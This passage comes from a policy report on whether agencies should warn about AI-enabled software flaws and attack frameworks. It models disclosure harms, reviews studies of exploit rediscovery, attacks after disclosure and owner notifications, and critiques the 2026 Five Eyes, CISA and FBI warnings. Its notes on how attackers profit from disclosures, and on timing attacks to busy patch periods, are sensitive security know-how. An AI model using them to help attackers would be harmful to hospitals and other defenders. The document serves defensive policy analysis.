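The first term, L/d, is what the harm would be if every attacker could exploit exposed systems from the start, since the average system stays exposed for 1/d weeks. The second term subtracts the harm that attackers don't do while they are still learning. This reduction comes from pairs of a system that is still exposed and an attacker who can't yet exploit it. These pairs start at a share of 1 − a and disappear at a rate of d + r, because a pair ends when the system is repaired or the attacker learns to exploit it. Over all weeks, they add up to (1 − a)/(d + r).

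| Case | Repair rate (*d*) | Learning rate (*r*) | Able at once (*a*) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 25L |
| Warning, with faster repair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 6.5L |
| Warning, with no faster repair | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 44L |
| Silence, but the secret spreads quickly | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 42L |

In this example, the warning makes 30% of attackers able to attack immediately and cuts the average time until an attacker is able from 50 weeks to 7. These assumptions are pessimistic, but their direction is realistic, since *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and further. The warning still reduces expected harm by about three-quarters, because the average system is exposed for 10 weeks instead of 50. If defenders ignore the warning, expected harm rises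 by about three-quarters.

The warning breaks even when it raises the repair rate to about 3.3% a week. Defenders only have to improve enough on what they would have done anyway, even if attackers still move faster. If the secret was going to spread quickly, the break-even rate falls to about 2.1%, so almost any improvement justifies the warning. Shapiro and Siegel make this point about weaknesses that attackers can already see. But if defenders have no remedy and *d* cannot rise, anything that helps attackers adds to the harm, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's nuclear example.

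The case for silence is stronger when a secret spreads slowly. Naked Security reports a study in which 15% to 20% of software flaws were rediscovered within a year, or about 0.3% to 0.4% a week. At those rates, silence leads to losses of roughly 7L to 9L, and a warning has to raise the repair rate to between 8% and 10% a week to break even. The data predate today's AI models, which may find the same flaws much sooner.

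The formula can also be used to check whether a private notice would do as well as a public one. Suppose hospitals that receive a private notice repair at the 10% rate, while attackers keep learning at only 2%. If the notice reaches every hospital, expected harm falls to about 1.7L, much less than under the public warning. If it reaches only half, the rest remain as exposed as they would be with no disclosure, and expected harm is about 13L, twice that under the public warning. To match the public warning, the private notice has to reach about four in five hospitals, or more if it leaks.

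### What the model leaves out

Attackers differ in skill, which a single learning rate doesn't capture. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses similar mathematics to study whether developers should withhold AI models, and finds that withholding delays only those who can't get the capability another way. With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated adversaries have about a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders. Opportunistic criminals may have almost no chance. Silence about a weakness could likewise delay opportunistic criminals for a long time but barely slow a foreign intelligence service, so its value depends on which group would do most of the damage.

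The smooth curves are also a simplification. Research cited in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found that the total number of exploits grew roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. This growth starts fast and then slows, but unlike the model's curve, it never levels off. Attackers may also move to another target when one is repaired, in which case the formula overstates the benefit of a warning.

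The formula also leaves out false alarms, because it treats the threat as certain and repair as free. In the table, the first warning saves 18.5L. If the threat has only a 50% chance of being real, the expected saving is about 9L, and the agency should compare that with what hospitals would spend on precautions.

A false alarm also reduces trust in the agency, which makes later warnings less effective. If hospitals respond to the next warning at 3% a week instead of 10%, the response rate is just below break-even, and the warning does more harm than silence even if the threat is real.

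Finally, the formula gives no value to intelligence. An agency could count the loss of its access to foreign networks as a harm of issuing a warning, but outsiders could not check its estimate. Swire's later work, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises, suggests that the people who decide whether to disclose something may have incentives that differ widely from what would be best for society. An agency that both defends networks and breaks into them could reach almost any answer by choosing a large enough number for the intelligence it would lose.

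## What attackers learn from a disclosure

Keeping an attack capability secret protects hospitals only while attackers have not discovered it themselves, and only if they would act on a disclosure. For software flaws, researchers have measured both independent discovery by attackers and attacks that follow disclosure. Their results support the first two premises of the argument against warnings better than the third.

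### How long a secret lasts

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group in the exploit trade that they call BUSBY. For each one, they checked whether anyone outside the group had since found the underlying flaw and made it public.

The 127 exploits with usable dates had an estimated average life of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than about eighteen months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was open, reliably predicted a long life. The sample may have been too small to show a link, but for now an agency can't tell from a flaw's type how long it will stay secret.

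Ablon and Bogart also estimated the share of a stockpile that outsiders would discover and disclose in a given period. The median was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over a year and about 40% over the full fourteen years. The same data can support a yearly risk twice as high as the annual median. If exploits die at a constant rate, as the lifespan model assumes, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13% die each year. The annual figure is a median across very uneven years, which may explain part of the gap.

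*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw before the software's maker released a fix. Of 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android and the OpenSSL encryption library, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The first version of the study had higher rates, including the 15% to 20% a year that Naked Security reported. The team then removed some Chrome "duplicates" that came from one person reporting twice or from Google's automatic testing system repeating itself.

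| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 200 exploits from one private group | 2,679 flaws in four software projects |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw before the fix |
| Rate within three months | 0.9% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.8% | 10.2% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

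In the harm formula, these figures would put attackers' learning rate under silence at roughly 0.1% to 0.5% a week.

The samples probably explain much of the difference. BUSBY's specialists wanted flaws they could use in operations, and may have looked in different places and used different methods from people who report flaws to makers for a reward. Ablon and Bogart think their data resemble the arsenal of a sophisticated state. Herr and colleagues object that such a small, secret dataset is hard to check, but they also decline to apply their own rates to flaws that intelligence agencies hold. A flaw that a widely available model can find in the hospital records system is probably more like those in the Herr sample, because many people could run the same search.

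Both studies probably miss rediscoveries by the finders an agency fears most, criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services that tell nobody about the flaws they find. Public records can omit even well-meaning finders. Two parties independently discovered Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

### Attackers who already knew

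Some attackers who find a flaw and keep it secret leave traces. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), a study from the antivirus company Symantec, used download records from 11 million computers to find when malicious files that exploited known flaws had first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was publicly disclosed, someone had been using that flaw in secret.

"Before We Knew It" identified 18 software flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers had secretly exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied, but attacks using one flaw, which the Stuxnet worm also used, reached about 1.5 million.

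Bilge and Dumitras studied only flaws that attackers had used, so their results cannot show what share of secret flaws attackers know about. But the results do show that ten months without a detected attack is poor evidence that no attacker knows about a flaw. The third premise does not hold in such cases.

### What happens after publication

Some of the same study's figures favour silence. Attackers clearly read the announcements, or learn from others who do. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting them rose by a factor of at least 183. Bilge and Dumitras also examined a larger group of flaws that attackers eventually used against computers in the records. For 42% of them, the first exploit appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

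The size of the jump is less certain. Bilge and Dumitras used downloads by customers who had agreed to share their records to measure attacks before disclosure, and antivirus detections to measure them afterwards. The antivirus software could recognise many of the files only once Symantec knew what to look for, so some of the increase may come from the change in measurement. The starting numbers were also very small, so an attack that spread from one computer to a thousand counts as a thousandfold rise. The records covered only Symantec's customers and executable files, so the method missed many secret attacks that the company's analysts had found by hand.

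Attackers who expect a disclosure may also act sooner. In 2011, attackers used a software flaw against the security company RSA. In the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed, they sent the same exploit file to 15 organisations. Bilge and Dumitras treat this as anecdotal evidence that attackers try to use an exploit while it still works. If so, a leak of an agency's publication date could bring some attacks forward.

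A disclosure often comes with a patch, which makes it hard to tell whether attackers are responding to the disclosure or the patch. To separate the effects, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and patched flaws. On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they gradually rose again. Patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then faded.

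That spike matters when an agency considers quieter options. If the records company includes its repairs in a routine update without announcing them, attackers can still learn where the flaws were by examining the update, and hospitals have no special reason to install it quickly. Attackers may learn more from the fix than they would have from a vague warning.

Arora and colleagues also found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly, which is almost the opposite of what Bilge and Dumitras saw. The data source may explain some of the conflict. Arora and colleagues used data from the Honeynet Project, which studies attackers by setting up decoy computers. Decoys are good at catching people who scan the internet for any vulnerable computer, but Bilge and Dumitras point out that they are unlikely to catch the rare, targeted attacks for which attackers mostly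 use secret flaws. Software makers may also patch the most dangerous flaws first, and those would attract more attacks with or without a patch.

Unlike the previous two studies, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure, in which the discoverer tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which makers or security companies hear first. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

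The totals matched because the attacks also ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham take this as a sign that defenders put countermeasures in place faster, so attackers moved on to other flaws. Ransbotham and Mitra's earlier paper from the same project, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer total attacks after immediate disclosure.

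This is the most useful evidence on the third premise, and it supports silence less clearly than the Symantec figures do. If full disclosure had only helped attackers, the total number of attacks should have risen. But alerts record attempts whether or not they succeed, and early attempts are more likely to succeed because fewer firms have repaired their systems. The same number of attacks could do more damage if they came earlier.

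Another weakness of the comparison is that nobody assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure at random, and more alerts would not fix that. A discoverer may go public because the maker ignored a private report, or because attackers are already using the flaw, and either could make attacks come sooner. The 960 firms were also paying a security company to watch their networks. A small clinic would probably react more slowly, and Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that disclosure may do more harm to poorer or less sophisticated groups.

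They found that full disclosure helped attackers most when many other flaws were coming out at the same time, perhaps because attackers deliberately strike when security staff are overloaded. This finding has become more important since 2015, because AI tools that find hundreds of flaws in one product could make such busy periods normal. An agency that can choose when to disclose has a reason to avoid the week of a large batch of fixes.

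### What a hint is worth

These studies cover flaws whose details somebody published, but a warning may contain much less, perhaps only the name of a product. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced developer who hears that a particular piece of software has a flaw can often find it. Many researchers therefore avoid even hypothetical remarks about their current work. One interviewee described how, once somebody publishes a flaw, others crowd into the same code to look for more.

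Herr and colleagues give a similar example. Anyone who had followed the flaws that two well-known researchers published in early 2017 would have concluded that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to search. Later finders might never have seen the details of a flaw, but they had a clue about where to look.

This evidence is testimony from specialists, and nobody in these studies measured how much time a hint saves. It is still a good reason to treat the name of the records system as sensitive, but a much weaker reason to withhold a general warning, which doesn't narrow down the attacker's possible targets.

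### How AI changes the figures

Human specialists were already fairly quick to write an exploit once they had found a flaw. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days. They finished almost a third of their exploits within a week, but one in ten took more than 90 days. Landolt and colleagues estimate that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit in hours. Their estimate starts from a patch, which shows roughly where the flaw is, rather than from a flaw the attacker has already found. Even so, it suggests that defenders can no longer count on the slow cases that once gave them months. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the NCSC advises organisations to assume that attackers have already got in, because the time to patch may shrink.

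Models may also let more attackers act on a disclosure. According to the RUSI commentary, an exploit for an unknown browser flaw costs between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. The commentary also cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at some kinds of penetration test on a working company network. Ablon and Bogart attributed most of an exploit's price to scarcity, not to the labour of writing it. If models make exploits plentiful, gangs that could not afford them before can start to use newly published flaws.

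Older studies give reasons to expect that two people using the same AI model would find more of the same flaws than two people using different methods. Ablon and Bogart thought the low rate of overlap they found might reflect a difference in technique, because automatic testing and manual analysis tend to turn up different flaws. They added that teams using the same methods could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Herr and colleagues counted it as a rediscovery when Google's automatic testing system and an outsider found the same Chrome flaw. They also argued that attackers are likely to get hold of a widely available tool, and a popular AI model is such a tool.

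Overlap would increase even if models had no shared habits. Suppose each searcher finds a random 5% of the flaws in the records system. A particular searcher then has a 5% chance of having found any one flaw that the agency is keeping secret, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent searchers has found it. If better models raise each searcher's share to 20%, the chance that at least one of the ten has found it rises to about 89%. The 5% and 20% figures are invented, but the chance rises whenever searches become more thorough or more numerous.

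However, large programs may contain so many flaws that even thorough searchers find different ones. An earlier Anthropic model found 22 flaws in Firefox, 14 of them serious, and Mythos Preview later helped to find 271, so the first search had evidently missed many. Findings may also differ because users give a model different instructions and amounts of computing time. Researchers could measure the overlap directly by giving several teams the same model and software, keeping them apart, and comparing what they find.

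More rediscovery can also help defenders, because the software's maker may be the one who finds the flaw. If Mozilla finds and fixes a flaw that a gang was saving, the gang can no longer use it against users who have updated. But more rediscovery makes secrecy less worthwhile for an agency, which loses the benefit of keeping the flaw whether a friend or an enemy finds it.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough upper limit on how long a capability can stay exclusive. AISI's latest estimate of that lag is four to seven months, which is between a twentieth and a twelfth of the average life of a BUSBY exploit. Attackers might get the capability sooner through a rival company's model or stolen accounts. The limit could also be too low, because the lag is measured from the closed model's release and an agency may learn what the model can do before then.

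Suppose the agency in the hospital case keeps quiet about a specific flaw for six months after the model's release. The chance that an outsider finds and publishes the flaw in that time is about 3% at Ablon and Bogart's annual rate, and more than 20% at the Android rate. Both figures come from a period when people did most of the searching, so they are least misleading while few outsiders can use the model. Once an open-weight equivalent is out, the true risk is probably higher, though how much higher is a guess. This favours setting an end date for the secrecy, rather than leaving it open, and having the maker prepare a fix in the meantime.

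### A direction without a recipe

The studies of attacks all start from a particular flaw, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a warning such as "AI models can now find unknown flaws in hospital software". Readers of that warning would still have to find a flaw, so the immediate increase in attacks would probably be smaller than those in the Symantec records.

The long-term effect could be worse, however. Attacks on a published flaw decline as defenders repair it, but an attacker who tries AI tools because of a warning and finds that they work can keep using them against one flaw after another. The total number of attacks might then rise, even though the warning contained nothing an attacker could use immediately.

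Researchers could use the ARTEX alerts of November 2026 to estimate whether the publicity attracted new users. They could repeat their early-November count of exposed ARTEX control panels for several weeks after the FBI's alert and compare the trend with that of a similar tool that no agency had named. A fall in the count would not necessarily mean fewer users, since some operators may have responded to the alert by hiding their panels.

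## What defenders do when they are warned

In the harm formula, a warning helps only if it makes defenders repair or isolate their systems faster. Researchers have measured this effect for notices about particular flaws by notifying some owners but not others, then scanning their systems. Most owners did nothing, and most of those who acted did so within days.

### Notices to owners

In January 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested warnings on 44,790 websites with security flaws (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). Most of the sites ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites, and an update would have fixed them. The other 925 had flaws in their own code that, as far as the team knew, nobody had reported.

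The team randomly divided the sites into five equal groups. It warned one group through general addresses such as info@, one through the domains' registered owners, one through the hosting companies, and one through national response teams and similar bodies that could pass the message on. The fifth group, the control, was not warned until the experiment ended. After about a month, the shares of sites that attackers could no longer exploit were as follows.

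| | Known WordPress flaws | Unreported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Notice | 25.8% | 12.6% |

Notices helped the 925 sites whose owners had no other way to learn of the flaw much more than the WordPress sites, many of which were being updated anyway. Hospitals in the hypothetical case would also not learn of the flaw without a notice, so one might help them more than the WordPress figures suggest. But the 925 sites were among the 10,000 most visited on the web and probably had more technical staff than a small clinic. Many could also repair their own code, whereas a hospital has to wait for the records company to do it.

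Delivery was the biggest problem. Recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%, but about 40% of the opened reports led to a repair. Half of the WordPress sites that were to be contacted at a general address had no working one. Five hosting companies responsible for 2,082 sites did not open any of the reports, and neither did ten of the twenty national response teams, although all ten had replied to the email. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts at scale as a challenge.

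These results weaken the premise that an agency could protect defenders without a public warning. In the earlier example, a private notice had to reach about four in five hospitals to match a public warning. An agency would probably do better than a university team, at least when notifying several hundred hospitals that know its name.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) sent notices about exposed industrial control equipment, badly configured firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. They varied the recipient and the wording. Writing directly to the network's operator and including the details in the message worked best. After two weeks, operators who received such a message were 2.4 times as likely as the comparison group to have fixed at least one firewall problem, and three times as likely to have fixed exposed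 industrial equipment. Even so, no more than 18% of them had fixed anything, and many had repaired only some of their machines.

Warning operators through official bodies worked less well than contacting them directly. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of the operators who had received a detailed message directly had acted. The figure was 3.1% when the researchers wrote to national response teams, and 1.4% when they asked the American team, US-CERT, to pass the information on. The researchers suspected that US-CERT had not passed it on.

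The evidence is less clear on how much detail a notice needs. Detailed messages initially did about 55% better than short ones, but the difference shrank and was not statistically significant. Stock and colleagues later emailed full details to the sites in their control group, and the owners of WordPress sites in that group repaired fewer sites than owners who had received only a link. Spam filters may have caught the longer messages.

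### A short burst of repairs

The effect of a notice fades quickly. In the first week, 5.1% of the WordPress sites in the control group became safe, compared with 6.1% to 7.8% in the groups that Stock and colleagues notified. By the second week, the gap had almost closed. In the firewall experiment, the notified group was making repairs at the same pace as the comparison group by the fifth day.

The earlier harm table was calculated on the assumption that a successful warning raises the repair rate for good. Suppose instead that a share *p* of owners repair at once and the rest keep repairing at 2% a week. Expected harm is then (1 − *p*) × 44.2L, where 44.2L is the harm from a warning that defenders ignore. Expected harm from silence is 25L, so about 43% of owners must repair at once for the warning to do no more harm than silence. If attackers were going to learn the secret quickly anyway,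 expected harm from silence is 41.7L, and about 6% is enough.

In these experiments, the notices led an extra 2.5% to 11% of recipients to make repairs. The upper figure is generous because it includes operators who fixed only one machine. Gains of that size could justify disclosing a secret that is about to spread, but not one that would otherwise have stayed hidden for a year.

Notices about famous flaws have produced much better results. Stock and colleagues cite a study in which notices about Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw, raised the number of patched servers by about 50%. In another campaign, 90% of nine million servers that attackers could have used to flood other networks were no longer vulnerable within seven weeks. Heartbleed had heavy press coverage and its own website, so server owners had probably heard of it before the notice arrived. A public warning may therefore make private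 notices more effective, and comparing the two as alternatives would miss this effect.

### A public list with deadlines

Since November 2021, CISA has published a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using. *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, requires federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. The catalogue is public, but the directive doesn't require anyone else to act on it.

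*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations to measure how quickly they fixed flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited. Organisations resolved half of the listed flaws within 175 days and half of the unlisted ones within 621 days. On average, they fixed 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies bound by a directive to meet these deadlines were 63% more likely than other organisations to do so.

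CISA's own figures also show that exposure fell more where the deadlines are compulsory. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal civilian agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. Those volunteers probably care more about security than most, so 31% may overstate the effect of advice alone. At best, hospitals outside federal control would respond as the volunteers did.

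It is unclear how much of the faster repair is due to the list, because CISA adds a flaw only when attackers are using it and a fix or other remedy exists, and both facts would speed up repairs without any list. Bitsight's *Slicing through CISA's KEV Catalog* reports that organisations fix critical flaws 2.5 times faster when they are on the list. For medium-severity flaws, the report found almost no difference, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*. If a listing were enough to make organisations hurry, they should have fixed medium-severity flaws faster too. They seem to combine the listing with their own view of the danger.

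Listing a flaw can be worthwhile even if it accounts for only a small part of the gap. If repairs proceed at a constant rate, the two medians correspond to about 2.8% a week for listed flaws and 0.8% for unlisted ones. Under the same assumptions about attackers as before, a warning breaks even if it raises the rate from 0.8% to about 1%, which is roughly an eighth of the difference between the two rates.

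CISA leaves problems that have no remedy out of the catalogue, so it is a poor guide to warnings about them. Fuel gauges are a closer parallel, because owners could protect themselves by disconnecting the equipment. Bitsight's *Thousands of Exposed Fuel Gauges Just Left the Internet* describes a fall in the number of gauges reachable online in the same months that industry associations issued advisories and worked with CISA. The timing is encouraging, though owners may have had other reasons for disconnecting them.

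### Warning fatigue

People may respond less to each warning as they receive more of them. There is less evidence of this among system owners than the frequent complaints about it suggest. A month after their first notices, Li and colleagues sent a reminder to half of the operators who had done nothing, and it had no measurable effect. None of their notices about servers that could flood other networks had a measurable effect either. Several earlier campaigns had covered that problem.

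Both results are consistent with warning fatigue, but a simpler explanation is that the operators who ignored the first message were disproportionately those who couldn't act or didn't care, and they would have ignored the second even if they had received few warnings before. Stock and colleagues' reminders did persuade some more people to open the reports. To isolate fatigue, researchers would have to randomize how many earlier warnings each owner received.

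According to *Make notifications great again*, recipients may distrust, overlook or misunderstand a notice, and these problems multiply as notices become more common. The sender's identity might help, but in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues describe past findings on senders and framing as often inconsistent.

Some organisations pay attention and still can't keep up. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) summarises a study in which the security company Qualys examined a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations. The organisations were closing about 400 million more cases a year than before, yet the share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure had risen from 56% to 63%. A team in that position may have to postpone one repair to hurry another. Figures that track only the flaw in the warning would show the faster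 repair but not the delay to the other.

Authorities in six countries issued statements about AI-enabled attacks between 24 November and 5 December 2026. An organisation that had acted on the first statement would have found little new to do in most of the others.

### Five warnings about AI

The five main English-language warnings of 2026 became more specific as the year went on.

| Warning | Detail | Audience | Action requested |
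|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes, 22 June | A threat exists and is arriving sooner than expected | Governments and businesses | Act early and be ready to adapt |
| Canada, 25 October | The class of attack, one tool and one attacking group | Canadian organisations, especially critical infrastructure | Strengthen logins, patch promptly, rehearse fast-moving incidents |
| NCSC, 24 November | The class of attack, and a rise since September | Organisations at risk in Britain | Deal with familiar weaknesses |
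| CISA, 30 November | The class of attack and five tools | Organisations in general | Reduce exposure, improve detection, rehearse the response |
| FBI, 5 December | The class of attack, some targeted sectors and indicators of compromise | Businesses and public bodies | Look for suspicious activity, fix flaws, report break-ins |

The June statement was a forecast by the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), the agencies said that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months instead of years. An attacker could have learned as much from the AI companies, whose leaders made a similar point in August. In the open letter that CBS News reported, they wrote of a "limited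 window" for strengthening defences.

By October, a group called Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026). The bulletin treats the group's identity as less important than the existence of a framework that others can reuse. The agency had warned for some time that AI was lowering the barriers to attack, and the bulletin explains that it repeated the warning because activities made public that week gave it "new urgency".

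None of the five notices names a vulnerable product or explains an attack method, so in the hospital case none would name the records system. The Canadian, CISA and FBI notices do add names or traces that help readers recognise an attack. Unlike these five, the notices in the experiments told each owner exactly which site or machine was at risk. Readers of a general warning have to work out whether it applies to them, so even fewer may act on it. But a general warning also reaches people nobody has an address for.

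Some practitioners thought the warnings came too late. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, who wanted a fourth company to hear about an attack that the FBI had already seen at three others. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said the government should act like a weather station. He added that a warned organisation may later have to answer for what it did in response. That gives managers a reason to act even if they learned little from the warning, and the reason is probably stronger when the warning is public, because insurers, customers and journalists can read it too.

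### Should a warning name the tools?

CISA's alert is the hardest of the five to judge because CISA says the five attack tools it named add speed and scale but no new techniques.

When a warning names a tool, a security team can search for it in its own records and its suppliers' threat reports, and check whether its detection software recognises it. Greig describes the tools as penetration-testing platforms, which companies also use to test their own security, so a team that finds one can check whether a colleague was running an authorised test. An agency can also connect victims' cases more easily if they all use the same name for the tool.

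Attackers can also use a list of tool names to choose what to use. The list in CISA's alert came with an official statement that the tools had featured in numerous incidents, some at federal agencies, and made attacks faster, which is what a criminal would want from them. Defenders could follow nearly all of CISA's advice without knowing any of the names. CISA advises them to watch for bursts of activity and disabled security software, which are signs of automated attacks in general. The alert contains no indicators for individual tools and instead links to material from the FBI, Microsoft, Google and others.

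How much the catalogue helps attackers depends on what they lack. Ian Gray of the intelligence company Flashpoint told Otto that the tools are free and that criminals are still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people were looking for tutors and offering to work for nothing to learn. These people already know what they want, so a list of names would help them little. That could change if someone sells the tools as a hosted service, which Gray thinks may happen. A buyer would then need little skill, and a name might be enough to find a seller.

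CISA had a good case for naming ARTEX. The Canadian agency, Microsoft and the FBI had all published its name in the previous six weeks, and defenders could use the FBI's November report to look for it. The case for naming the other four is weaker, because the alert gave readers less to act on. CISA could have sent those names to security companies and sector groups, along with any indicators it had, and told the public only that ARTEX was one of several. The names would probably have leaked, but they would have been less prominent without official publication. But leaving them out might have led some defenders to look only for ARTEX. On the available evidence, both the harm and the benefit of publishing the four names look small.

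### Did the advice need to mention AI?

The agencies mostly repeated long-standing advice. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, summarizes CISA's message as a call for the same protections with more urgency. An agency worried about advertising AI tools could have published the advice without giving the reason for it.

Leaving out the AI capability would have weakened some of the advice. The Canadian bulletin tells organisations to practise for incidents that unfold in hours instead of days, and to decide in advance who can isolate a network. A hospital that normally calls a meeting before shutting down its records system needs to know why it may not have time for one. CISA's advice about bursts of activity also makes more sense to readers who know that software may be running the attack.

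For the rest, supporters of disclosure reply that urgency and budgets depend on the reason given. Managers have heard "patch faster" for decades, so security staff who want money or permission for an outage need to say what has changed. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities offers some support for this. Organisations should fix critical flaws whether or not CISA lists them, but they do it much sooner when CISA says attackers are using them. However, that comparison has the selection problems described above, and "attackers are using this flaw" is a more precise reason than "attackers are using AI".

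No published study shows that mentioning AI makes organisations act faster. CISA could test this cheaply, because it already scans the systems of organisations that enrol in its service. It could email all of them the same advice, include the explanation about AI for a random half, and compare how quickly the two halves close their exposed systems. The AI threat is already public, so organisations that didn't receive the explanation could still learn about it elsewhere.

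Even a good reason to act is little use to an organisation without the means to respond. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Eichenbaum and Thomas both wanted the federal government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators could share. Explaining the AI threat to such a hospital's board, or to the officials who fund it, may do more good than explaining it to the IT staff, who probably already knew they were behind on patches.

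## How governments decide whether to disclose a vulnerability

Governments already have written rules for handling secret software flaws, and an agency that learned of an AI-enabled attack capability would probably consult those rules first. Companies and independent researchers mostly use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the software's maker before telling the public. Intelligence agencies first go through an equities process, in which officials decide whether to tell the maker at all. "Equities" are different departments' interests in a flaw, such as fixing it or using it to spy.

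### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In July 2026, agencies in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published joint advice for software makers, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. If a researcher found a flaw in the hospital records system and the company followed that advice, the case would go roughly like this.

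1. **Report.** The researcher sends the company a summary of the flaw and, ideally, a minimal demonstration. The company already has a public policy that sets out what testing it allows and promises not to sue people who act in good faith.
2. **Confirmation.** The company replies within two or three business days, checks that the flaw is real and judges how dangerous it is. It doesn't assume that hospitals have set up their other defences properly.
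3. **Deadline.** The two sides agree on a date for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45.
4. **Fix.** The company writes a patch, lets the researcher check it, and looks for similar flaws in the rest of the product.
5. **Publication.** The company describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy in a public notice. It also gives the flaw a number in the CVE list, an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

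Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw unrepaired for years. But if the records company misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway, leaving hospitals with a publicly known flaw and no patch. A national body such as CISA can step in when a company doesn't answer or when several companies share the same flaw.

CISA and its partners are wary of long embargoes, which are agreed periods of silence before publication, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime and each additional person who knows about it could leak it. The agencies also discourage silent fixes, such as including a repair in a routine update without mentioning it, because users are less likely to install them. The NSA and Britain's NCSC both signed this advice, although the warning about long embargoes applies equally to flaws that intelligence agencies keep for themselves.

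Since July 2025, Project Zero has also tried announcing a flaw's existence early. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and the product, along with the deadline, but no technical details. This is meant to give companies that build on the product time to prepare for the patch. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a product's name can be enough for an expert to find the flaw, so Project Zero is assuming that the benefit of preparation outweighs this risk.

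AI is putting pressure on every step of this process. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They also list outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other large organisations that may have come from rushed patching. A hospital could reasonably hesitate before installing a patch that might crash its records system. In October, OpenAI responded to the rising numbers with a five-stage plan for handling the flaws its models find. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

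### The American process

The United States has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process since 2010. The government published detailed rules for it in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked top-secret NSA attack tools (Dark Reading, 2017). Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, officials disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

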